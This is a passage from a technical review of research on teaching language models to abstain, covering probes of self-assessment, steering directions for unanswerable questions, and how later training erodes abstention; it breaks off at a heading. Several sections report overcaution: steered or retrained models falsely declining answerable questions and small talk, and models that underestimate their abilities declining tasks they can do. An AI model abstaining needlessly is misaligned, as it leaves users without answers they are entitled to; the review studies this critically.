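On the held-out medical topics, the predictions of the Qwen3.5-9B copy had a correlation of 0.94 with the original model's consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. The copy gave high predictions for many questions on which the original model reliably chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the score from blind guessing. This minimum would be expected if the copy could not detect the original model's confident errors. Guessing gives the right answer about a quarter of the time, so a prediction below 25% makes sense only if the original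 model is expected to choose a wrong option consistently.

A copy that cannot tell the original model's confident errors from its correct answers also does best by making high predictions for both. If the original gives its main answer to each of 100 questions with 95% probability, and 80 of those answers are right, the copy should predict about a 76% chance of being right (0.95 × 0.80) on every question.

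The two correlations do not prove that the copy used consistency alone. If it did, accuracy and consistency would have a correlation of about 0.86 (0.81 divided by 0.94). If the true figure is lower, the copy had also learned something else about where the original model goes wrong.

On arithmetic questions with four options, the same model's predictions instead correlated more with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), so it was catching confident errors. The held-out topic was multiplication by one-digit numbers, which was much closer to the training data than ophthalmology was, because the training set included multiplication by two- and three-digit numbers.

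### Testing every model on every dataset

To find out whether arithmetic was a special case or just similar to the training data, Yax and colleagues tested the models trained on each of the five datasets on the held-out topics of all five. For each combination, they subtracted the predictions' correlation with consistency from their correlation with accuracy. A positive difference means that the predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency.

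| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 |

The predictions of models trained on arithmetic stopped following accuracy as soon as the subject changed, and arithmetic questions gave no advantage to models trained on other subjects. The last row shows that the predictions of models trained on eleven MMLU-Pro subjects followed consistency instead, even on the three held-out subjects of the same exam.

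In a second analysis, Yax and colleagues used another model to turn each question into a list of numbers, with similar questions getting similar lists. They then measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from its 100 nearest neighbours in each training set. The farther away a question was, the more the prediction resembled consistency instead of accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). But 24,000 of the test questions are arithmetic, so part of this trend may come from a difference between arithmetic and other questions.

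The models' predictions began to follow consistency early in training. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, with more training, the predictions matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the held-out topics. The models had apparently memorized which training questions they got wrong.

Yax and colleagues compare this to an outside observer learning someone's track record, since a model trained on arithmetic becomes familiar with its own performance there. That doesn't easily explain how Qwen3.5-9B picked out individual errors within a type of multiplication it had not trained on. Perhaps the copy had become better at multiplying. Its training labels revealed the answers, because if the original model put 97% on one option and the label gave its accuracy as 0.01, that option had to be wrong. After 108,000 such problems, the copy may have been able to spot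 mistakes by working out the right answer, which would not help it with ophthalmology.

When they retrained the models with the probe halfway through the network, predictions on the other subjects still followed consistency, but the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic fell from 0.27 to 0.02. So the probe was not just reading consistency from the final layer, where that is easy to do. The drop on arithmetic would also make sense if the copy needed its later layers to finish the calculation.

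### Admitting doubt and admitting confident errors

If abstention training works the same way, it could teach a model to admit ignorance on any subject when its answers vary from one attempt to the next. When the model is confidently wrong, it might learn to do so only on questions close to its training data. For example, a model that calls Schlingensief a painter half the time and a film director the other half would learn to decline the question. If it called him a painter every time, it would keep doing so unless the training had covered German theatre.

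Reinforcement learning also has a problem with confident errors. GRPO learns from differences in score between a model's answers, so if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, GRPO can't train it to abstain. Many of the wrong answers that Wei and colleagues' model still gave on Natural Questions may have been errors of this kind.

Developers can also measure how much a model's answers vary without any extra training, by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. On subjects far from those used in training, then, training may mostly provide a similar measure with less computation.

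### Evidence for wider transfer

Two other studies report that self-assessment transfers well. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to estimate the chance that an answer was right. They used about 20,000 of the models' own answers, graded as right or wrong, though 1,000 worked almost as well. These models were given the answer before assessing it, unlike the models in the later experiment.

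The estimates were about as good on social science, which the training data barely covered, as on other subjects. They also carried over between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and the fine-tuned models were less confident than untrained ones on questions with no known answer. The test most unlike the training data, which contained no code, was a set of 62 programming problems. The ranking score, where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.66 to 0.85 for Mistral 7B and from 0.57 to 0.80 for Llama 2 7B. The Llama figure means very little, because that model solved only two of the problems. Its calibration error was also 46 percentage points, so it was presumably about 50% confident on average but was right 3% of the time.

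Kapoor and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out what the models had learned. In one, they replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so a model could learn only which questions tend to produce errors. A model trained this way did surprisingly well, so some of the skill came from recognizing hard questions, but it did much worse than one trained on the real answers.

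In the other, Mistral 7B learned to judge Llama 2 7B's answers and did so better than Llama 2 itself. Mistral had no access to Llama's internal state, so it could not have been detecting how certain Llama was. More likely, it compared the answers with its own knowledge. This comparison can catch Llama's confident errors, but only those Mistral doesn't share. The result also makes "self-knowledge" a doubtful name for the skill. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, likewise question the common assumption that a model's stated confidence reflects its own ability to answer the question.

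### Asking a model whether it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tested a model on each question in two separate conversations. They asked for the answer in one and only whether the model knew it in the other. The model scored one point for a correct answer and one for correctly reporting whether it knew the answer. When they rewarded only the report, the model learned to say "I don't know" to every question, which made its reports easy to get right.

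Ordinary training is awkward here because the score depends on two separate conversations, so the model was trained with an evolution strategy instead. Each step made 32 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy on 256 questions, and shifted the model's weights towards the changes that scored well. Training ran for 750 steps and used only TriviaQA questions.

The table gives *d′* before and after training for three sizes of Qwen2.5. Here, *d′* measures how well the model's "Yes, I know" separates questions it gets right from questions it gets wrong.

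| Test set | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trained) | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.29 → 1.02 | 0.64 → 0.94 |
| FreebaseQA (trivia) | 0.30 → 1.12 | 0.27 → 1.17 | 0.73 → 0.99 |
| Natural Questions | 0.19 → 0.79 | 0.34 → 0.84 | 0.53 → 0.68 |
| WebQuestions | 0.39 → 0.66 | 0.19 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.65 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.08 → 0.22 | 0.25 → 0.39 | 0.19 → 0.53 |

Training produced gains on every test set, and the smaller models improved a lot on the first three new ones. Three commercial models from late 2025 scored between 0.68 and 0.95 on TriviaQA without this training. Park and colleagues also reran two earlier methods. Their version of Kapoor's method cut the 7B model's calibration error from 61% to 4% but raised *d′* only from 0.64 to 0.77. The other method, R-Tuning, lowered *d′* for a 1.5B model.

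A model with a higher *d′* does not necessarily admit ignorance more often. For TriviaQA, the paper also reports how often each model said it knew the answer, separately for right and wrong answers.

| Model | Says it knows, of right answers: before | After | Says it knows, of wrong answers: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 58% | 58% | 50% | 23% |
| 3B | 23% | 71% | 15% | 31% |
| 7B | 48% | 81% | 24% | 47% |

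The 1.5B model improved as hoped. Before training, the two larger models too rarely predicted that they would be right. Training made them predict this much more often, including on questions they got wrong. The 7B model now predicts that it will be right on nearly half of the questions it gets wrong.

The ability did carry over to abstention. Park and colleagues gave the models a single prompt that asked for an answer but allowed "I don't know", a format not used in training. The share of questions on which a model's choice to answer or abstain matched its knowledge rose from 60% to 78% for the 3B model and from 60% to 67% for the 7B model.

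### The test in other languages

Park and colleagues also tested the models in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, although all the self-assessment training was in English. They report gains in all three languages for the 1.5B model. The last two columns below were calculated from the paper's figures for accuracy, overall agreement and *d′*.

| Language | Correct answers after training | *d′* before | *d′* after | Admits ignorance, of wrong answers: before | After |
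|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 6% | 0.08 | 0.29 | 7% | 3% |
| Korean | 2% | 0.27 | 0.42 | 75% | 64% |
| Spanish | 8% | 0.49 | 0.63 | 16% | 35% |

The trained model got 94% of the Chinese questions wrong but admitted ignorance on almost none of them. Training had made it slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones in Chinese, but also less likely to admit ignorance. It admitted ignorance more often after training only in Spanish. The 3B model's *d′* also rose in all three languages, but both models got almost every Korean question wrong, so the change in *d′* has little practical value in Korean.

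### Could these tests tell the two signals apart?

Neither study sorted errors by how consistently the model made them, so their results don't show whether training helped with confident errors. A model that had learned only to detect when its answers vary between attempts would improve on all of Park and colleagues' English tests, because answers that vary are more often wrong in any subject.

Their test with invented facts comes closest to separating the explanations. They taught the 1.5B model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then trained its self-assessment on TriviaQA. Its *d′* on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They argue that the model could not have relied on familiar names because the events were fictional. But it got about half of the fictional questions right, which suggests that the test mixed questions it had studied with questions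 it had not. If so, it could have done well by recognizing the wording of the questions it had studied. It probably also answered those questions more consistently, so consistency could also have predicted which answers were right.

Kapoor and colleagues have somewhat better evidence that their models learned more than consistency. One of their baselines measured consistency directly by sampling ten answers to each open-ended question and counting how many agreed with the model's main answer. It was very poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones, while the fine-tuned models did much better. However, ten samples give only a rough measure, and the baseline used untuned sampling settings. Seeing the answer may also matter a lot, since a model can do some checks only once an answer has been proposed.

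A more decisive test would use only questions that a model answers the same way every time, in a subject far from the training data. If the model's confidence were still higher for right answers than for wrong ones, it would have to be based on something other than consistency. The results of Yax and colleagues suggest that small models would mostly fail this test when they have to predict whether they will be right before answering.

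Larger models might do better. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2026) tested whether models could use their own confidence, rather than asking them about themselves. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasing signs that they could use it and could anticipate their own answers, though anticipating an answer is different from knowing that it is wrong.

### What models believe about themselves in general

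A model might predict fairly well whether it will answer a single question correctly and still have a poor idea of what it can do overall. Barkan and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that a lack of awareness of their own capabilities limits how well models perform as agents.

The problem persists in newer models. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, published December 5, 2026) reports quick experiments that asked the newest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt that normally tells them. The models identified their family but not their version or size, and they tended to underestimate their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on an index of overall capability. Access to the web and to tools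 for testing themselves barely changed the models' estimates, and most of the change came from working out how recent their training data was. Variengien suggests that the models' descriptions of themselves may come more from text about older models than from their own experience in training. A model that underestimates its abilities could easily decline tasks it can do.

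## Whether models share one internal signal for unanswerable questions

The payphone problem lacks a price, and the question about George Orwell and *Tom Sawyer* contains a mistake. If a model represents both flaws with the same internal signal, training it to act on that signal with payphone problems should also change how it handles the Orwell question. The training may not carry over if the model represents the flaws separately. Several groups have looked inside models for a common signal and found one that different kinds of ignorance partly share, but it may have more to do with withholding answers than with recognizing ignorance.

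### Directions and steering

At each layer, a model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers, its activations. In Qwen3-4B the list has 2,560 entries, so we can picture it as a point in a space with 2,560 dimensions. To look for a signal, researchers run the model on answerable and unanswerable questions, average the activations for each group and subtract:

*d* = mean(unanswerable) − mean(answerable)

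The result is a direction in that space. A new question's score is how far its activations lie along *d*. If unanswerable questions score higher, the activations contain information about answerability, but the model might not use it. Steering tests this by adding a multiple of *d* to the activations *h* while the model is working:

*h*′ = *h* + *αd*

If the model uses the direction, a positive *α* should make it abstain more and a negative *α* less. Researchers compare the effect with that of a random direction, because a large enough change in any direction disrupts a model.

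Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity. In 2,560 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so a value of 0.3 is well above chance. But at 0.3, only 9% (0.3 squared) of either direction's squared length lies along the other.

### Impossible questions that models answer anyway

The cotangent of −540° is undefined, but a model may reply that it is 0. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) asked whether models fail to detect that such questions are impossible or detect it and answer anyway. They built 800 pairs of mathematics questions and 800 pairs of Python questions, matching each impossible question with a similar answerable one. They tested eleven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

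Before computing a direction, the researchers removed the main ways in which answerable questions differ from one another, such as topic and format. The direction separated impossible from answerable questions with an average ranking score of 0.939, where 0.5 is chance, and scores ranged from 0.841 to 0.993 across models and subjects. The activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Six base models, which had no assistant training, averaged 0.977 on the mathematics questions, so the signal mostly comes from learning to predict text.

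In labelled replies from four of the models, 184 of 386 usable replies to impossible questions acknowledged the problem and the other 202 gave an answer. Du and Hu conclude that the models encode the impossibility but that this signal doesn't trigger abstention. Their main evidence is that the direction is almost unrelated to the one for safety refusals, with an average similarity of 0.087. That is weak evidence about admitting ignorance, since there is no obvious reason a model would represent an impossible sum as harmful.

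In a second, more relevant comparison, they computed another direction from impossible questions alone, separating those a model had acknowledged as impossible from those it had answered. Its similarity to the recognition direction averaged 0.40. The models' internal signals for recognizing impossibility and acknowledging it therefore overlap only partly. This agrees with Li and Gu's finding that training changed abstention while their probes worked as well as before.

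The evidence that models recognize unanswerable questions is weakest for the kinds of question the paper uses as examples. Across eight models, scores were near perfect where the flaw is visible on the surface, as in division by zero (0.97 or higher) and square roots of negative numbers (0.999 or higher). Scores were between 0.67 and 0.87 for undefined trigonometric values, such as the cotangent of −540°, and as low as 0.55, close to chance, for inverting a matrix that has no inverse. Spotting the flaw in these two cases takes some calculation, so a model that answers 0 may often have missed it.

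Expressions like 84 ÷ 0 are also rare in ordinary text. Du and Hu checked that the direction did not just reflect length or difficulty, but it could still partly reflect how unusual the text is.

Steering models along the direction changes their behaviour. Adding it made models call solvable problems invalid, and subtracting it made them answer impossible questions they had previously flagged. In ten of the 16 combinations of model, subject and steering sign (adding or subtracting), the direction changed behaviour by 33 to 52 percentage points more than a random direction did. Only Mistral-7B responded this strongly in both subjects and with both signs. Steering worked less well on questions about a passage that lacks the answer, where adding the direction gained only 4 to 24 points.

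### Using a direction on other kinds of questions

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) studied questions about passages that may not contain the answer. They used four datasets to compute directions for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and compared each direction with a trained classifier that can weight every activation separately.

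On new questions from the same dataset, the classifier caught about 87% of the unanswerable ones and the direction caught about 83%. On the other datasets, recall fell by an average of 30.2% for the classifier and 7.4% for the direction, probably because the classifier had learned patterns specific to its own dataset.

Much of the direction's remaining loss came from the threshold Lavi and colleagues had set. Unanswerable questions scored higher than answerable ones in every dataset, but the best threshold differed between datasets. After they reset it for each dataset, the direction performed within 2.6% of one derived from that dataset. Damani and colleagues' confidence training had a similar problem on new subjects, where the model could still rank its answers but its confidence was too high or too low.

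In all four datasets, questions are unanswerable because the passage lacks the needed fact. Both groups also tested their directions on other material. The table shows ranking scores for Du and Hu, and F1 scores with the threshold reset for Lavi and colleagues. Guessing would give an F1 score of roughly 50.

| Source | Direction computed from | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Hu | Impossible mathematics or code | The other of the two | About 0.86 |
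| Du and Hu | Impossible mathematics | Arithmetic with missing facts | 0.64–0.98 |
| Du and Hu | Impossible mathematics | False premises | 0.59–0.90 |
| Lavi and colleagues | Passages without the answer | Matters of opinion and unsettled questions | 71–79 |
| Lavi and colleagues | Passages without the answer | False premises | 59–62 |

A direction's score drops by only 0.08 on average between mathematics and code. This seems to be better evidence that the two subjects share most of a signal for unanswerability than that they don't share a single one, as Du and Hu argue. Their result for missing facts needs more caution, because the unanswerable versions are shorter and length alone separates them from the answerable ones almost perfectly. On a subset matched for length, the average score was still 0.80.

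Lavi and colleagues' direction did worst on questions with false premises, where it was only slightly better than guessing. If a model relied on this direction, training it to abstain when a passage lacks a fact would be unlikely to make it correct false premises.

### A shared component that also affects small talk

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, described earlier directions as aligning "only partially across benchmarks" and tried to extract what those directions have in common. They computed separate directions for missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics problems and false premises in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Similarity between pairs of directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.57.

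They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the single direction that best fits all three. It accounted for 55% to 67% of their combined squared length. If three directions all have the same similarity *c* to one another, this share is

(1 + 2*c*) / 3

Three unrelated directions would therefore give 33%, and three identical ones would give 100%. The result is close to halfway between. In these models, the shared direction was nearly identical to the plain average of the three, so the decomposition added little.

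Lim and colleagues tested the shared direction by adding it while the models processed answerable questions that they had been answering. The models then abstained on 78% to 100% of these questions, compared with at most 13% for a random direction. On TriviaQA, which was not used to find the direction, they abstained on 88% to 93%.

The TriviaQA result, which the paper presents as transfer to a held-out benchmark, does show that the direction works on new material. But every TriviaQA question has an answer, so all the abstentions are false. Some replies are also worse than an admission of ignorance. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra), the steered Gemma replied that neither man had any children.

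Lim and colleagues also tried four sets of 50 prompts from outside the original benchmarks. Abstaining is appropriate for the first three sets but not for the fourth, which consists of small talk.

| Prompts | Abstention before steering | Abstention after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Matters of opinion | 20–24% | 92–98% |
| Ambiguous questions | 0–14% | 88–92% |
| Recent or changing facts | 2–44% | 94–96% |
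| Small talk | 8–14% | 64–90% |

The first three rows fit the idea that one signal covers many kinds of ignorance. The last row suggests a less useful explanation. When someone wrote "Hey man, what's up?", the steered Llama replied that there was no earlier conversation or context. The 64% for Qwen understates the effect because 13 of its 50 replies were too garbled to count. It abstained in 32 of the other 37, or 86%.

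If we treat small talk as the answerable questions and pool the other three sets, *d′* went from about 0.4 to 0.3 for Llama and from about 0 to 0.5 for Gemma. With so few prompts, neither change means much. Steering made both models abstain on nearly everything, and they were still poor at telling when they should. Lim and colleagues suggest that the direction captures "broader response withholding."

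The strength of the steering accounts for some of this. The researchers chose a strength that made the models abstain on nearly as many answerable questions as possible without producing too much garbled text. For Llama and Qwen, the added vector was about two-thirds as long as a typical activation. Adding a vector that large might override whatever distinction the model was making.

Older results in an appendix by Du and Hu show how much the strength of the push along a direction can matter. Averaged over eight models, the strength with the best overall results raised refusals by 17 percentage points on impossible mathematics questions and by 4 on solvable ones, relative to a random direction. The strength that produced the most refusals raised them by 58 and 53 points, respectively. The smaller figures are a little optimistic because Du and Hu chose the best strength for each model after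 seeing the results and used a keyword count that they later replaced with a stricter method. Still, a small push can apparently be fairly selective. Abstention training may likewise be selective when it is brief but become much less so if it goes on too long.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) found evidence in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* that the overlap extends to unfamiliar subjects. They built pairs of questions that differ in only one phrase. In one pair, the question is when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year that identifies which film. In another, the question is who wrote a novel, either *Pride and Prejudice* or one that doesn't exist. In Qwen3-4B, steering along the direction for ambiguous questions also changed abstention on invented subjects, and vice versa. Here too, adding either direction increased false abstentions.

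A shared direction might also reflect the model's upcoming response instead of the problem with the question. By the end of a prompt, the model's activations may already encode "I don't know," and they would then look similar regardless of why the question is unanswerable.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this a serious possibility. It used matched prompts to compare refusals due to ignorance with safety refusals. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. That is higher than any similarity Lim and colleagues found between kinds of unanswerability, although the models and methods differ. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all six of their models refused, so the model was about to refuse in every case. However, the two kinds of refusal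 were not interchangeable. A probe trained to detect refusals due to ignorance was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, compared with 50% for guessing.

Researchers could separate the explanations by computing each direction only from unanswerable questions that the model goes on to answer. If the directions for missing facts and false premises still agreed, the model would have to be representing something the questions themselves have in common. That would be much better evidence that training on one kind of question could generalize to the other.

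### Familiar names and knowledge gaps

When a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, any internal signal of that gap has to come from its memory. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions that indicate whether a model recognizes an athlete or a film. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many components that ideally each correspond to one concept. Although they trained the autoencoders on a base model, the directions also affected refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism.

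Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model for its time. Components that promote "I can't answer" are active by default for any question, and components for known people and things switch them off. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. The researchers made it reply fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess by artificially activating the "known answer" components.

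The circuit fails when a model recognizes a name but has little other information about the person. Recognizing the name switches off the default refusal, and the model makes up an answer. For instance, when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous paper that he did not write.

This mechanism tracks whether a subject is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows a particular fact about it. A model that had often seen Christoph Schlingensief's name in lists of festival guests but never learned what he did would be more likely to invent an occupation for him than for someone it had never heard of. Training that strengthened the default would mostly make the model abstain more often on obscure names, including some it does know the facts about. It would help less with gaps in the model's knowledge of famous people.

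Familiarity could also explain why labels based on other models' mistakes worked nearly as well for Cheng and colleagues, since a name unfamiliar to one model is usually unfamiliar to others.

Name recognition would not help with the other kinds of ignorance either. Orwell and *Tom Sawyer* are both famous, so familiarity should make a model more likely to answer the false-premise question about them, and the payphone problem contains no name to recognize.

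Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the full mechanism is probably more complicated. But the components that promote "I can't answer" also become active when the model corrects a false premise or lacks information. The model may therefore have separate detectors for different kinds of ignorance that all trigger the same response. If so, training that strengthened this response would make the model abstain more often everywhere, including in small talk. Improving a single detector would help only with the kind of ignorance it detects.

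## How later training strengthens or erodes abstention

Developers usually keep training a model after they have taught it to abstain. They may train it to reason at length, solve mathematics problems or learn a company's records, and nearly all the new examples have answers. If abstention depends on one shared tendency to withhold answers, as the steering experiments suggest, this later training could weaken it on every subject, whereas if abstention consists of separate habits, it should weaken mainly on questions similar to the new examples.

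### How AbstentionBench measures abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues built *AbstentionBench* from a shortlist of 82 datasets, keeping those where abstaining was the right response to some questions. They also took problems from GSM8K, GPQA and the mathematics sections of MMLU, and paired each with an unanswerable copy made by deleting the background before the final question.

The benchmark is described as having over 35,000 unanswerable questions, but that number seems to include the answerable ones. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) gives a total of 35,935 items, answerable and unanswerable together. If about 45% are unanswerable, as in Arora and colleagues' test, the benchmark has about 16,000 unanswerable questions.

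Llama 3.1 8B Instruct judges whether each response is an abstention. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of about 150 responses, and GPT-4o did only one point better. The judge's prompt includes the benchmark's label for whether the model should have abstained, which may bias its judgment towards that label when a response is vague. This would raise every model's score but should matter less when comparing models.

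Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 and found average recall between 43% and 71%. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion.

### Tülu 3, stage by stage

Tülu 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released a copy from each stage of training. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics. The table shows averages over all the benchmark's datasets.

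| Stage | Recall, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy on answerable questions, 8B | The same, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 44% | 49% | 42% | 50% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| After preference optimization | 53% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51% | 66% | 75% | 79% |

Over the first two stages, recall rose for most of the six kinds of ignorance. The exception was underspecified context, where recall dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Underspecified context accounts for 12 of the benchmark's 30 question sets, which helps explain why the 8B model's average did not rise in the first stage.

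Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained few problems with missing context. The data did include the training portion of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with. Seven of the benchmark's question sets also come from CoCoNot, and they cover every kind of ignorance except underspecified context. If the training portion covers the same kinds, abstention improved where the model had seen examples and got worse where it hadn't, as the patchwork hypothesis predicts.

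This evidence is only a correlation. The training data may also have included many mathematics problems and reading passages that always had an answer, which would teach a model to answer that type of question even when information is missing. Comparing gains on the CoCoNot sets with those on other sets of the same kind would help distinguish the explanations.

Kirichenko and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning on checkable answers degrades abstention. For Tülu, average abstention fell by only two points in the small model and one point in the large model, and the judge's errors could explain these drops.

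### Training models to reason

The benchmark's best-known result, that reasoning training lowers abstention by 24% on average, comes from two pairs of models. Abstention recall fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for a version that DeepSeek trained to reason, and from 71% for Qwen2.5 32B to 43% for s1.1. The 24% is the average of these drops in percentage points. In relative terms, the models lost about a third of their correct abstentions.

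Both reasoning models learned by imitating written-out reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning. The test may also have exaggerated the drop. The researchers stopped the models' reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and added "Final Answer:" to s1.1's reasoning before it replied. That cue probably makes a model less likely to ask for missing information.

Tsvilodub and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2026 on six pairs of models, including newer ones from the Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Falcon-H1 families. Half of their 1,000 questions came from *AbstentionBench* and half from a set of arithmetic problems with one value removed. All the models had a prompt warning that information might be missing, but the reasoning models still handled unanswerable questions worse than answerable ones. In four of the six pairs, the ordinary version handled unanswerable questions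 better than answerable ones.

Their main statistic compares the gap between answering and abstaining in the two groups. Some of the difference could come from reasoning models answering better, so it doesn't measure how much abstention dropped. The largest models they tested have 32 billion parameters, so neither study shows how the strongest models of late 2026 behave.

At least some of the loss is reversible. Four reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, with a reward for stopping once they had identified a gap. They gained 17.5 points of recall on average and lost 3 points of accuracy. The training questions came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions, so only the individual questions were new.

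### Reinforcement learning on solvable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) provide better evidence about reinforcement learning in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models on about 40,000 solvable competition mathematics problems and found that refusals of unanswerable questions fell by more than 80% in some cases. They then repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, which another model had made by deleting a condition or making it vague.

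A correct answer or a correct "I don't know" earned 1 point, and everything else earned 0. Needless refusals carried no extra penalty, unlike in *Abstain-R1*. The table shows refusal rates on two sets of unanswerable questions.

| Model | Arithmetic: solvable problems only | Arithmetic: with 10% unanswerable | Factual questions: solvable problems only | Factual questions: with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
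| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The mixed training had a large effect on both sets for the three larger models, but the smallest model barely changed on arithmetic. It is the same size as the model Zhou and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on TimeQA, so small size may have contributed to that model's failure too.

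The mixed training lowered accuracy in mathematics only slightly, by 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems and by 5 points or less on the other four sets, so the models did not simply refuse everything in the subject they had trained on.

The 99% score on factual questions is less convincing than it looks, because a model that had learned to attempt mathematics and decline everything else would score the same. The questions come from SelfAware, and Shi and colleagues used only the unanswerable ones, as R-Tuning did. None of their tests of answerable questions covered general facts. The loss of abstention is clearer, since a model that refuses only 1% of unanswerable factual questions has plainly stopped abstaining on them. Training on mathematics alone therefore left three of the four models with almost no abstention on a subject outside that training.

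### Rewriting 2.5% of the training data

*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, from September 2026, traces abstention to individual training examples. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on 64,000 examples from Tülu 3's training data. They then estimated how much each example had affected the models' tendency to abstain, using the formula

influence of example *z* = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *f* is the average log-probability of suitable abstentions on 300 separate questions, *L*(*z*) is the loss on the example, and *H* describes how the training loss curves around the model's current weights. A positive score predicts that giving the example slightly more weight in training would make abstention more likely.

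For each model, the researchers picked the 1,600 highest-scoring examples, which they called helpful, and the 1,600 lowest-scoring, which they called harmful. One helpful example pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland* with a refusal. A harmful one pairs the question of whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" with a confident comparison.

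They retrained each model from the start after altering one group of examples, 2.5% of the data. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had small and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the responses with statements such as "I am unable to provide a useful response" reliably raised abstention, and replacing them with eager agreement lowered it. Rewriting the same number of randomly chosen examples had a much smaller effect.

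For each model, the table shows the group whose rewriting raised recall most. This was the harmful group for every model except Gemma. The false-abstention rates and *d′* are estimates based on the published recall, precision and accuracy.

| Model | Recall: before | Recall: after | False-abstention rate: before | False-abstention rate: after | *d′*: before | *d′*: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
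| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 49% | 14% | 24% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 63% | 13% | 29% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 63% | 13% | 26% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 63% | 11% | 24% | 1.1 | 1.0 |

False abstentions roughly doubled in most of the models, though the researchers describe the over-refusal as a minor penalty. The rewritten examples made the models more likely to abstain but no better at choosing when to. This is unsurprising, because the researchers drew the replacement responses from 80 generic statements and assigned them to whatever questions the ranking had selected, answerable or not.

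The shift varied by type of question, however. Recall rose most on questions with unknown answers or false premises, which made up most of the 300 questions used to score the examples. It rose much less on matters of opinion and underspecified context. On underspecified context, rewriting the selected examples often worked less well than rewriting random ones, which had smaller but more even effects. Because of this variation, the models seem to have learned to decline certain types of question more often, including answerable ones.

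The scoring questions may make the effect look narrower than it was. Some came from CoCoNot and another dataset, both of which also supplied test questions. The questions were different, but their style may have been similar, so the models could have responded to the style as well as to the kind of ignorance.

The timing of the effects also varied. Rewriting the helpful examples often produced a large early rise in abstention that shrank as training continued, while rewriting the harmful ones tended to have a slower effect that kept growing. Gemma was again an exception, because rewriting the helpful examples had the larger effect by the end. The researchers measured each effect against an unaltered model at the same point in training, so a shrinking effect may mean that the unaltered model was catching up. Either way, a test halfway through training would have led to a different conclusion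 about which examples mattered.

### New facts and lost caution

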